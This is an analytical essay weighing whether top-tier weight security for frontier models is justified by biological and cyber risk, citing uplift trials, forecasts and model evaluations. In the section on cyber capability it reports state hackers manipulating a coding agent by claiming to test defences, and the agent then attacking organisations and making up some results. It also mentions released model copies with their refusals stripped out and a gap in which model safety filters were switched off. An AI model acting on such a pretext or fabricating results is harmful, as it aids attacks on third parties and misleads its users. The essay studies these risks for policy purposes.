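American companies had made similar accusations earlier. In February 2026, according to Just Security, an American online journal, Anthropic said that three of the same companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

A terrorist group could not run a campaign like this, but it could download the resulting model. The agencies accuse Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models to build its Kimi series, and a Kimi model is now the leading open-weight model. The agencies also list Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2. If the accusations are right, some of the ability of American closed models is already reaching the public without anyone stealing weights, and SL5 would not slow this.

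Distillation might pass on less in biology than in other subjects, since an imitator can learn only from the answers it receives and the filters should block the most dangerous ones. In a related test, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from its own service to see whether paraphrasing Claude's reasoning makes imitation harder. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, paraphrasing clearly reduced what the imitators gained in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. The defence covered only one model, and Anthropic described it as not yet highly robust.

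### Working for a contractor

AI companies pay many people, mostly through outside firms, to talk to their models and rate the answers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters did not run on this traffic from May 2025, when it first released a model with those filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

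A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and also the records of what the filters would have blocked, so nobody noticed. Most of the outside firms' workers could hold open-ended conversations with the model. The firms vetted these workers themselves, and many could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers in the known-weapon case. Anthropic concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these firms before April 2026.

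Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during those months for harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercise transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and military uses.

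Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated contact. The short conversations are only mildly reassuring, because the figures work out at roughly 2,700 exchanges per person, so someone could have spread a long project over many sessions. The review is better evidence, though it relied on one model to detect anything suspicious. Anthropic also concluded that the discovery makes it more likely that there are other gaps of this kind it doesn't know about, and it raised its February assessment of the risk posed by its models from very low to low.

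In April 2026 Anthropic learned of a later, smaller incident on the same systems. A few contractors had obtained a digital key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters, but they did not get any weights.

An attacker who took this route could have used a frontier model without its filters just by getting hired as a contractor. To fix the fault, Anthropic only had to run filters it already had. That fix and better vetting would both cost far less than an SL5 data centre. However, the contractors could not have kept the model or retrained it to remove its learned refusals.

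### Why Anthropic stopped counting some thieves

Anthropic had already weighed jailbreaks against theft when it decided which thieves its security must stop. Its ASL-3 standard is the set of protections for models that may have crossed the known-weapon threshold. The original version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, widened the exclusion to sophisticated insiders of any kind and to "state-compromised" insiders, meaning employees whom a government has recruited or coerced, according to Anthropic's summary of the change.

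The argument for the change starts from the kind of person the known-weapon threshold concerns. Someone with basic technical training is unlikely to want a biological weapon and, even with help, unlikely to succeed in making one. The danger comes from giving unguarded access to a very large number of such people. Roughly,

extra attacks = *N* × *w* × *u*,

where *N* is the number of people who get unguarded access, *w* is the share of them who would try to make a weapon, and *u* is how much the model raises each one's chance of success. Suppose that one person in a million would try, and that the model raises the chance of success by ten percentage points. A universal jailbreak that reaches ten million people then leads to one extra successful attack on average. A stolen copy that stays with 1,000 government employees leads to 0.0001. On this view a company worried about known weapons should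 work on jailbreaks first, and needn't pay to stop the most sophisticated thieves.

The argument is sound as long as the thief keeps the model private. If the thief publishes it, *N* may be as large as for a jailbreak, and the company can fix a jailbreak but can't recall published weights. A state has good reasons not to publish, but an angry or idealistic employee might not, and the 2023 LLaMA leak began with people Meta had given access to the weights. Excluding sophisticated insiders is therefore harder to justify than excluding states, and RAND expects even SL3 security to deal with insiders.

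The argument also assumes that a jailbreak is easier to get than the weights, and Anthropic is working hard to change that. According to rud.is, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that it expected theft to become more attractive as it checked customers more closely and made imitation harder. A good filter therefore weakens the case for ignoring sophisticated thieves. The contractor gap partly supports the argument, since it gave thousands of people unguarded access without a theft. But it also shows that Anthropic had overlooked the easiest route in the same month that it revised its policy based on which route was easier.

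The timing was also convenient for Anthropic. In the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the ASL-3 standard, and a narrower standard was easier to meet. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The reasoning does not apply to novel weapons. One capable team is enough, so *N* hardly matters. The team has already decided to build a weapon, so *w* is close to one and the danger depends almost entirely on *u*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. The model would take the place of one of a few hundred specialists. The team would need its help for months, on unfamiliar problems, without anyone reading the questions. A private copy suits this work much better than a jailbreak that might stop working halfway through.

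Anthropic now makes the same distinction in its recommendations to the industry. It asks developers to guard against "opportunistic theft" for known weapons, and expects that novel weapons will require roughly SL4 security rather than SL5. If the May 2025 reasoning is broadly right, the danger from known weapons does little to justify SL5 unless stolen weights might be published, so most of the biological case for SL5 must depend on novel weapons.

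### What a few months' delay is worth

A supporter of SL5 can reply that the best closed models may be further ahead of open models than the usual figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are secret. It concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest, which would turn Epoch AI's four months into nearly eight. It also warns that testers often run open models through outside providers that may degrade them, which could make the gap look larger than it is. Raschka points out that companies may have reached a given score privately before releasing a model, and a state could steal the model during that time.

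The lead might also be larger in the skills that matter for weapons. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological filters off. On tests of expert-level biological knowledge, the model scored at or near the top of the open and closed models compared, and above every human expert. SecureBio was less sure what to conclude from its tests of longer practical tasks. Some companies are also limiting how quickly the public can use AI agents that operate specialised biological software, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*. A thief could connect a stolen model to such software without waiting.

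Even a short lead can matter if a threshold lies inside it. If a closed model crosses the novel-weapon threshold in January and no open model does so until August, a team that needs this help cannot download it for seven months. SL5 would protect those months, but only from the point when a stolen copy would otherwise have reached the team. Let *L* be the number of months before an open model catches up, and *s* the number before a stolen copy reaches the attacker, both counted from the day the closed model is ready. The extra security then delays the attacker by

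*L* − *s* months, or not at all if *s* is larger than *L*.

When the thief wants the weapon for itself, *s* may be close to zero, and SL5 protects nearly the whole lead. But most states that can defeat SL3 already have scientists who could do much of the work. When a terrorist group has to wait for a leak, *s* could be long. The Shadow Brokers, for example, published their main collection of hacking tools eight months after they first offered tools for sale. On most current estimates, a model that took that long to leak would be no better than one the group could already download.

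A delay reduces harm if defences improve in the meantime. Software defences can improve a lot in a few months. Anthropic held its Mythos 5 model back from general release and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, before others had the same hacking ability. Biological defences take longer to improve. Companies that make DNA to order could update their checks on suspicious orders fairly quickly, but even the record-breaking Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from a published genetic sequence to authorisation, and making enough doses took longer. A delay of three to eight months would help most if a government already had a plan and the closed model could speed up the work.

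These delays also don't add up from one model to the next. If SL5 kept attackers five months further behind, then ten new models later they would still be five months further behind, not fifty. Society would get five extra months to prepare for each new danger, for as long as companies kept paying for the security.

Closed models' lead over open ones could grow, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict how future open models will compare. Governments might restrict the release of the most capable open models, developers might remove dangerous knowledge during training, and companies might get better at preventing jailbreaks and imitation. Each of these changes would leave an attacker with fewer substitutes and make a stolen copy more valuable. That would strengthen the biological case for SL5, which is weaker now because an attacker can legally download a model only a few months behind.

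## Can biological risk clear the cost bar by itself?

For biological risk to justify SL5 alone, the biological harm that SL5 prevents must be worth more than the extra security costs. The expected benefit is

*B*(biological) = *P*(theft) × *q* × loss.

*P*(theft) is again the amount by which moving from SL3 to SL5 lowers the chance that a state steals the weights. The new term, *q*, is the chance that such a theft leads to a biological catastrophe that would not otherwise happen. It covers weapons the state makes for itself and weapons a terrorist group makes after second-hand spread, but not attacks that would have succeeded anyway with a free model or a jailbreak. The loss is the harm one catastrophe would do, in dollars, including a value for each life lost. All figures have to cover the same period, such as the working life of a secure data centre.

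The benefit exceeds the cost *C* when

*q* > *C* ÷ (*P*(theft) × loss).

Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 adds $10 billion to security costs and cuts the chance of theft from 40% to 10%, and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. Then SL5 is worth buying if *q*, the chance that a theft leads to an extra catastrophe, exceeds $10 billion ÷ (0.3 × $10 trillion), or about 1 in 300. If an equally capable open-weight model appears halfway through the period in which the stolen copy would have been useful, the benefit halves and *q* must exceed about 1 in 150.

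| Change to the example | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 300 |
| An open model halves the useful period | 1 in 150 |
| Security costs $4 billion | 1 in 750 |
| Security costs $20 billion | 1 in 150 |
| SL5 cuts the chance of theft by only 10 points | 1 in 100 |
| A catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 1 in 30 |
| A catastrophe costs $100 trillion | 1 in 3,000 |

The fall in the chance of theft is the least uncertain of the three terms, although nobody has measured it. It cannot exceed 100 percentage points, and most experts think the leading states can defeat SL3 and would find SL5 much harder. Raising the estimate from 10 points to 60 changes the answer only sixfold. The loss is harder to estimate. At $10 million a life, roughly the value US government agencies use, a $10 trillion loss corresponds to a million deaths. Covid-19 killed several times as many people, and an engineered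 disease might be much worse.

But the result depends on *q*. A reasonable person could put it at 1 in 50 or at 1 in 100,000, and the break-even point lies between the two. Experiments on uplift are the best place to start narrowing that range, because the theft of a model that doesn't help anyone make a weapon can't cause a catastrophe.

### Novices in a real laboratory

By early 2025, AI models' test scores looked alarming. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models. These scores didn't show whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

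*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this question. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants tried five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They got a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but nobody taught them the methods. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

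The models made no detectable difference to the main result, completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, against five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6%). The clearest sign of help was in growing human cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but passed it among people who attended nearly every session.

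So few people finished the core tasks that, even if the models had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a virologist's skills, but it is only weak evidence about whether the models helped a little.

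The original analysis is already somewhat dated. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and join them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task, which made poor lab technique seem to be the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right pieces and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

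That 41% probably overstates the beginners' ability, since those who worked out the right plan may also have been the most able. Still, much of the failure happened at a step a person can do entirely on a computer, and the models had often given bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. A repeat of the trial today might well show more uplift.

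Two smaller experiments add a little evidence. In 2024 Anthropic had eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures and found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had ten novices. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports on the pilot, argues that such studies should describe how AI changes what people do instead of seeking a statistically firm yes or no. That is sensible advice for anyone improving a model's safeguards, but someone deciding whether to spend $10 billion needs at least a rough estimate of the effect.

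### Is hands-on skill a real barrier?

People who doubt that AI adds much biological risk usually appeal to tacit knowledge, which is skill that scientists acquire through practice and can't easily write down. They argue that even with a model's instructions for keeping a cell culture free of contamination, a beginner will contaminate it.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think this barrier is weaker than safety assessments assume. They examine a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive without being a chemist, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and argue that a model can put this into words. They then asked three 2024 models about recovering live poliovirus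 from synthetic DNA. The models gave accurate guidance, and they conclude that models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon.

The argument is more useful as a warning against complacency than as a measure of the risk. It shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a teacher, and that much supposedly unwritten knowledge can be written down. But evidence about explosives may not apply to viruses, and we can infer little from one success about how many amateurs tried and failed. Nobody in the study followed the models' guidance in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey also knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer, which the beginners in the 2025 trial often couldn't.

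That trial still partly supports them. Growing human cells was meant to require a trained eye and careful hands, but more than half of the beginners managed it with only the internet. Hong and colleagues had expected far fewer. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so videos may convey some of the knowledge that text can't. Drawing on long experience of laboratory work, Jia, Bostock and Mak similarly argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills, and that society shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience to protect it.

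If Brent and McKelvey are right, the case for SL5 gains less than one might expect, because one of their three models was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had published for anyone to download. If a free model from 2024 could already guide an amateur, stealing a better one adds less risk. Their argument implies a considerably higher total risk from AI and biology, but a higher *q* only to the extent that newer closed models can do something important that free ones can't.

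### Written plans, computer work and AI agents

AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compares novices using AI with novices using only the internet on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

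Tests of written attack plans have had less consistent results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. An earlier RAND experiment, with 15 teams and models from the summer of 2023, found no significant difference. The models' improvement over those two years may explain why the results differ.

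Before releasing one of its own models, Amazon then ran a much larger study and found no material biological uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 participants plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. In the biological part, each participant had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used the model from the start, some never used it, and some wrote a plan without it and used it to revise the plan the next day. Experts graded each plan four to six times without knowing whether the participant had used the model.

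Biological weapons showed the least uplift of the four kinds. Only the radiological plans met Amazon's standard for material uplift, and the company says it fixed this before wider release. Experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 19% of the biological plans, compared with 69% of the chemical ones. They also thought most of the biological plans would fail. The most pessimistic group estimated, on average, that a plan written with the model had a 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of reaching its casualty goal.

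Amazon's demanding standard accounts for some of the difference from Anthropic's result. Amazon counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appeared both among people who started with the model and among those who used it to revise. Modest help could fail that test. The companies also used different models and scoring. The Amazon study still makes it hard to believe that every frontier model would give every user a workable biological plan.

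Mistakes in the computer work were one thing that held novices back, and a capable AI agent, which carries out a series of steps with little supervision, might avoid them. Zhang's computer-based comparison found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same models, so the novices were often making the results worse. The beginners who chose the wrong DNA made the same kind of mistake. If an agent can do all the computer work correctly, its user only needs to follow its instructions at the laboratory bench.

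Public evidence on agents in biology is still thin. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND test whether agents can choose and operate specialised biological software, and call for targeted tests of agents' ability to design. Such software is also becoming powerful. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (2026) reports that scientists used Evo 2, a model that suggests designs for genomes, to create a new virus that kills the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus infects bacteria, not people, and could lead to treatments for infections that resist antibiotics, but the ability to create a working new virus also matters for novel weapons. The developers of Evo 2 have published its weights, so SL5 would not keep it from anyone.

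### What the trials don't measure

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects the problems that 16 people reported in interviews about uplift studies they had run. Most of these problems apply to the 2025 laboratory trial, and they don't all bias its result in the same direction.

Some limitations would make a trial understate the danger. Students paid by the hour are a poor substitute for a fanatic who will keep trying for years. People also get better at using AI, so a result from one summer may not hold the next. The models available can change during a study. GPT-5 came out on day 28 of the laboratory trial, so participants used different models at the start and end. People in a control group may also use AI when they aren't supposed to, although only 4 of the 76 in this trial reported doing so, and excluding them did not change the results.

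Other features would make a trial overstate the risk. The laboratory trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain without anyone noticing. It also split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a project from beginning to end. Paskov and colleagues add that a study can test only one or a few ways of making a weapon, and a poor result for one doesn't rule out the rest.

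For a decision about SL5, though, the most serious problem is that the main trials compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. That comparison tests whether AI as a whole makes biological attacks easier, but a decision about SL5 needs a comparison between people who have the best closed model and people who have the best free one, which none of the trials described here made. The nearest evidence comes from testing models alone. According to Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 on unwritten biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of the company's frontier closed models.

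The trials also studied beginners, whereas the biological case for SL5 depends mostly on trained teams. A biologist with a doctorate can spot a model's mistakes, ask better questions and do the laboratory work. They might gain much more from AI than a beginner, or they might gain little because they could have found the answers without it. No public trial has measured how much a frontier model helps a trained team create something new and dangerous, and nobody is likely to publish a detailed one.

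### From uplift to catastrophe

Experiments can measure how much a model helps, but not how many people would try to use that help. The only estimates of that number come from forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after the 2025 laboratory trial. They asked how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage.

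The forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk was 0.3%. It fell to 0.2% after they learned the result, because most had expected the models to help much more. They had predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but only 5% did. When they imagined a later trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, their median estimate rose to 0.7%. An earlier survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), covered 46 experts and 22 forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several new abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

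The forecasts suggest that much more capable models might add between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk. These figures are for the effect of such models existing, rather than of a state stealing one, but with some further assumptions they give a rough idea of *q*.

Suppose a state steals a model with these abilities and immediately publishes it. The added risk then starts about four months early, since current estimates put open models that far behind. Four months of added risk is 0.13 to 0.4 percentage points, so *q* would be between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 250. But a state would probably keep the model to itself. If only one theft in five leads to a public leak while the lead lasts, another hypothetical figure, *q* falls to between about 1 in 3,750 and 1 in 1,250. Both ends of that range are well below the example's 1 in 300. The stricter figure of 1 in 150 doesn't apply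 here, because the calculation already accounts for the arrival of an open model.

The shortfall is a factor of about 4 to 13, which is not large given how uncertain the inputs are. Several of them may understate the case for SL5. The calculation leaves out weapons the thief makes for its own use. It also uses medians, but expected harm depends on the average, which a few very high estimates can pull well above the median. A quarter of Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the original risk at 1% or more.

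Other inputs probably overstate the case for SL5. The forecasters included laboratory accidents. They also counted any outbreak that did at least $1 trillion of damage, and for a $1 trillion loss *q* would have to exceed 1 in 30. A leak that took several months would also use up most of the four-month lead.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give a reason not to rely heavily on any such number. They tried to set common danger thresholds for AI companies by estimating expected harm, which they define as the number of attempts, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm of a success. They then subtract the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it. They could produce estimates for hacking, although many of the inputs were their own judgements, but they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a figure.

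### The case that biological risk is enough

Supporters of SL5 can still make a case without most of the argument about beginners. A team that already has money, laboratories and trained staff might use a model that crosses the novel-weapon threshold to create a disease that spreads easily and that no existing vaccine or treatment can stop. Anthropic gives two reasons for worrying about biology in particular. Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and the materials are getting easier to obtain as DNA synthesis becomes cheaper and laboratory kits become standard.

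Nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights, so the danger may also grow after the theft. A state that wouldn't pursue a biological weapon today might in five years have a different government and better biological software to use with the model.

The threshold for *q* also depends on the size of the loss. If a novel pandemic would cost $100 trillion, *q* needs to exceed only 1 in 3,000, and the more worrying of the two estimates above would do so. At $1,000 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in 30,000. People who think an engineered pandemic could end civilisation will want to use an even higher figure for the loss.

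In this last step, *q* and the loss must describe the same event. The surveys asked about outbreaks that kill at least 100,000 people. An outbreak that costs $100 trillion would have to kill roughly ten million and is much less likely, so using the larger loss in the formula requires a lower *q*. If the larger catastrophe is a tenth as likely, the two changes cancel out. Very large losses strengthen the case only if the chance of a catastrophe falls more slowly than its size grows. That may be true of contagious diseases, since the difference between a large outbreak and a global one can be small, but nobody has good data on deliberate pandemics.

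### The case that it is not

An opponent can point out that most states able to defeat SL3 have their own scientists, and that terrorist groups have easier ways to get help. The opponent can also point to many cheaper measures that work however the attacker gets help. Suppliers can check DNA orders, companies can vet their contractors and strengthen their filters, and governments can fund better detection of new diseases and faster vaccines. Suppose that spending $500 million on checking DNA orders would stop half of the attacks that a stolen model could enable, as well as some that rely on free models or textbooks. SL5 would then have only half as much left to prevent, so the original *q* would have to be above 1 in 150 to justify spending another $10 billion on it. If SL4 would achieve most of the reduction in the chance of theft, only the remainder counts in favour of going on to SL5.

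This reply is weaker against a state's own weapons programme. A government can make its own DNA, so it doesn't need to fool a supplier, and it may be able to design a disease that evades a known vaccine. Cheaper measures work best against amateurs, who are also the least likely to benefit if a state steals the weights.

### When each side is right

Biological risk alone can justify the cost of protection if closed models stay far enough ahead of open ones. Suppose protection lowers the chance of theft by 30 percentage points, one in five thefts leads to a leak, and the loss would be $10 trillion. Spending $10 billion would then be justified once the lead reached about 17 months under the higher forecast, or just over four years under the lower one. The current lead is only about four to eight months, though restrictions on open-weight releases could lengthen it.

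A shorter lead would be enough if the thief itself would use the model to make a pandemic weapon. The thief would have to be a state, or a faction within one, that has laboratories and the will to use such a weapon but lacks the few experts the model replaces. North Korea is the nearest known candidate, though it is very unclear whether it has the will. Such a thief could use the model without waiting for the weights to leak, and cheaper measures would offer little protection. If intelligence agencies had good evidence of such a programme, the biological argument might justify SL5 with the current lead.

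If neither condition holds, spending $10 billion on SL5 is hard to justify by biological risk alone. Probably neither holds as of December 2026, though the evidence is too poor for much confidence. A model that helps only beginners with known weapons wouldn't change this, even if it helped them a great deal, because open models would soon offer the same help.

Better evidence would cost little compared with the $10 billion in the example. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about a five-thousandth of that amount. A similar trial could give trained biologists either the best closed model or the best open one and set them difficult but harmless work. This would measure the advantage that a thief gains over someone who downloads a free model, though not how many people want to cause a pandemic.

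## What do cyber capability, automated AI research and great-power rivalry add?

A state that stole a frontier model for its knowledge of biology would also get its skill at hacking and AI research, because the same weights contain all three. Most of the states that SL5 keeps out have their own biologists, so they would gain little from the model's biology. But they could use the model itself to do hacking and AI research, which they already do every day.

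### Offensive cyber capability

A hacker usually has to find a flaw in a computer's software, write a program that exploits it, and then work through the network towards something valuable. Few people can do this well, and each target takes them time. A capable model can do much of the work on many targets at once. A state with a hacking agency already has targets, staff and hidden networks to attack from, so it could use a stolen model as soon as the model was running, without a laboratory or an accomplice. War on the Rocks warns that a theft by China could soon lead to attacks on American financial markets and infrastructure, and that Russia's intelligence services could also do great damage.

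State hackers have already used a frontier model for cyberattacks without stealing it. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was testing defences, then left an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work to it. The agent attacked about thirty organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a few. It made up some of its results, so the hackers had to check its work. If the hackers had been running a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no record of the attacks and could not have cut off their access.

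Models have become much better at hacking since then. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only a few months earlier. In a test using flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had since fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause on a scale of one to five. Opus 4.6 got no higher than three, while Mythos Preview reached five, which means complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

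Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a way into a system and had a working exploit the next morning.

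These results come from Anthropic, which made the model and withheld most of the details because the owners of the software had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. But outside contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so a company would find it hard to build an excellent programming model that hackers couldn't use.

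A state can also attack through known software flaws if its targets are slow to fix them. *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, June 2026) described another test, in which Mythos Preview took hours to turn newly published flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits, a job that used to take weeks. The WannaCry attack hit computers whose owners had not installed a two-month-old update, and a model this fast would leave such owners much less time to install one.

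Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software first. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to combine several small weaknesses into a complete attack. OpenAI also slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. A restricted release makes jailbreaks and imitation harder because fewer people can use the model. But it does not stop anyone from copying the weights, and it gives a state without access more reason to try.

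### The attack on HAWK

Mythos Preview has also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. A digital signature scheme is a way to prove that a message or software update came from its claimed sender. HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate in a US government competition to choose new standards, and experts had examined it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The one researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in that branch of cryptography and gave advice mostly on how to organise the work.

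The attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so users would need keys twice as long for the same security. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work of recovering a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break. In a separate project, the model worked on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used block cipher, and sped up the best attack of its type by 200 to 800 times. That attack still needs far too much data to be usable.

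Neither result endangers any system in use, since HAWK was only a candidate and the full version of AES remains unbroken. They matter here because a different owner might have handled them differently. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and published the attack in July. $100,000 is a trivial sum for an intelligence agency, and an agency that found a similar flaw in a scheme people rely on would have good reason to tell nobody and could forge signatures for years.

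### Do hacking skills spread too fast to protect?

The main objection to the cyber argument, as in biology, is that open models catch up within months. *Sovereign by necessity?* summarises what British and American government testers found in July 2026 when they examined Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's predecessor to today's leading open-weight model.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
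| Recent browser flaws turned into full control (out of 41) | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network (out of 10) | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results are a good guide to what a thief could do, though not to what an ordinary customer can do. The closed models had a large lead on the hardest tasks, but a model that anyone can download had taken over a whole simulated network without help. Smaller models are also improving. In *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, the programmer jyn (2026) points out that GLM 5.3-flash, an open-weight model released in late August, runs on hardware costing about $5,000 to $15,000, and that other people have already published a copy with its refusals removed.

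A few months matter more in hacking than in biology, though, because a state can use the stolen model itself, even if it never leaks further. The effects can also last. Hackers who break into a power company in March may still have access in December, even after the company has fixed the flaw they used and everyone has an equally good model.

The other objection is that defenders gain from these models too. Carlini and colleagues compare them to fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. People once worried that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard defensive tool. Carlini and colleagues expect the same of AI in the long run, because developers will be able to fix bugs before release, but they warn that the transition may be turbulent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's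 window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last.

In October 2026, defenders nearly lost this advantage early. Several groups of researchers using an OpenAI model found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that they meant to release the fix before anyone announced the flaws, but the secret got out more than six hours early, so the defenders had to hurry even though they had found the flaws first.

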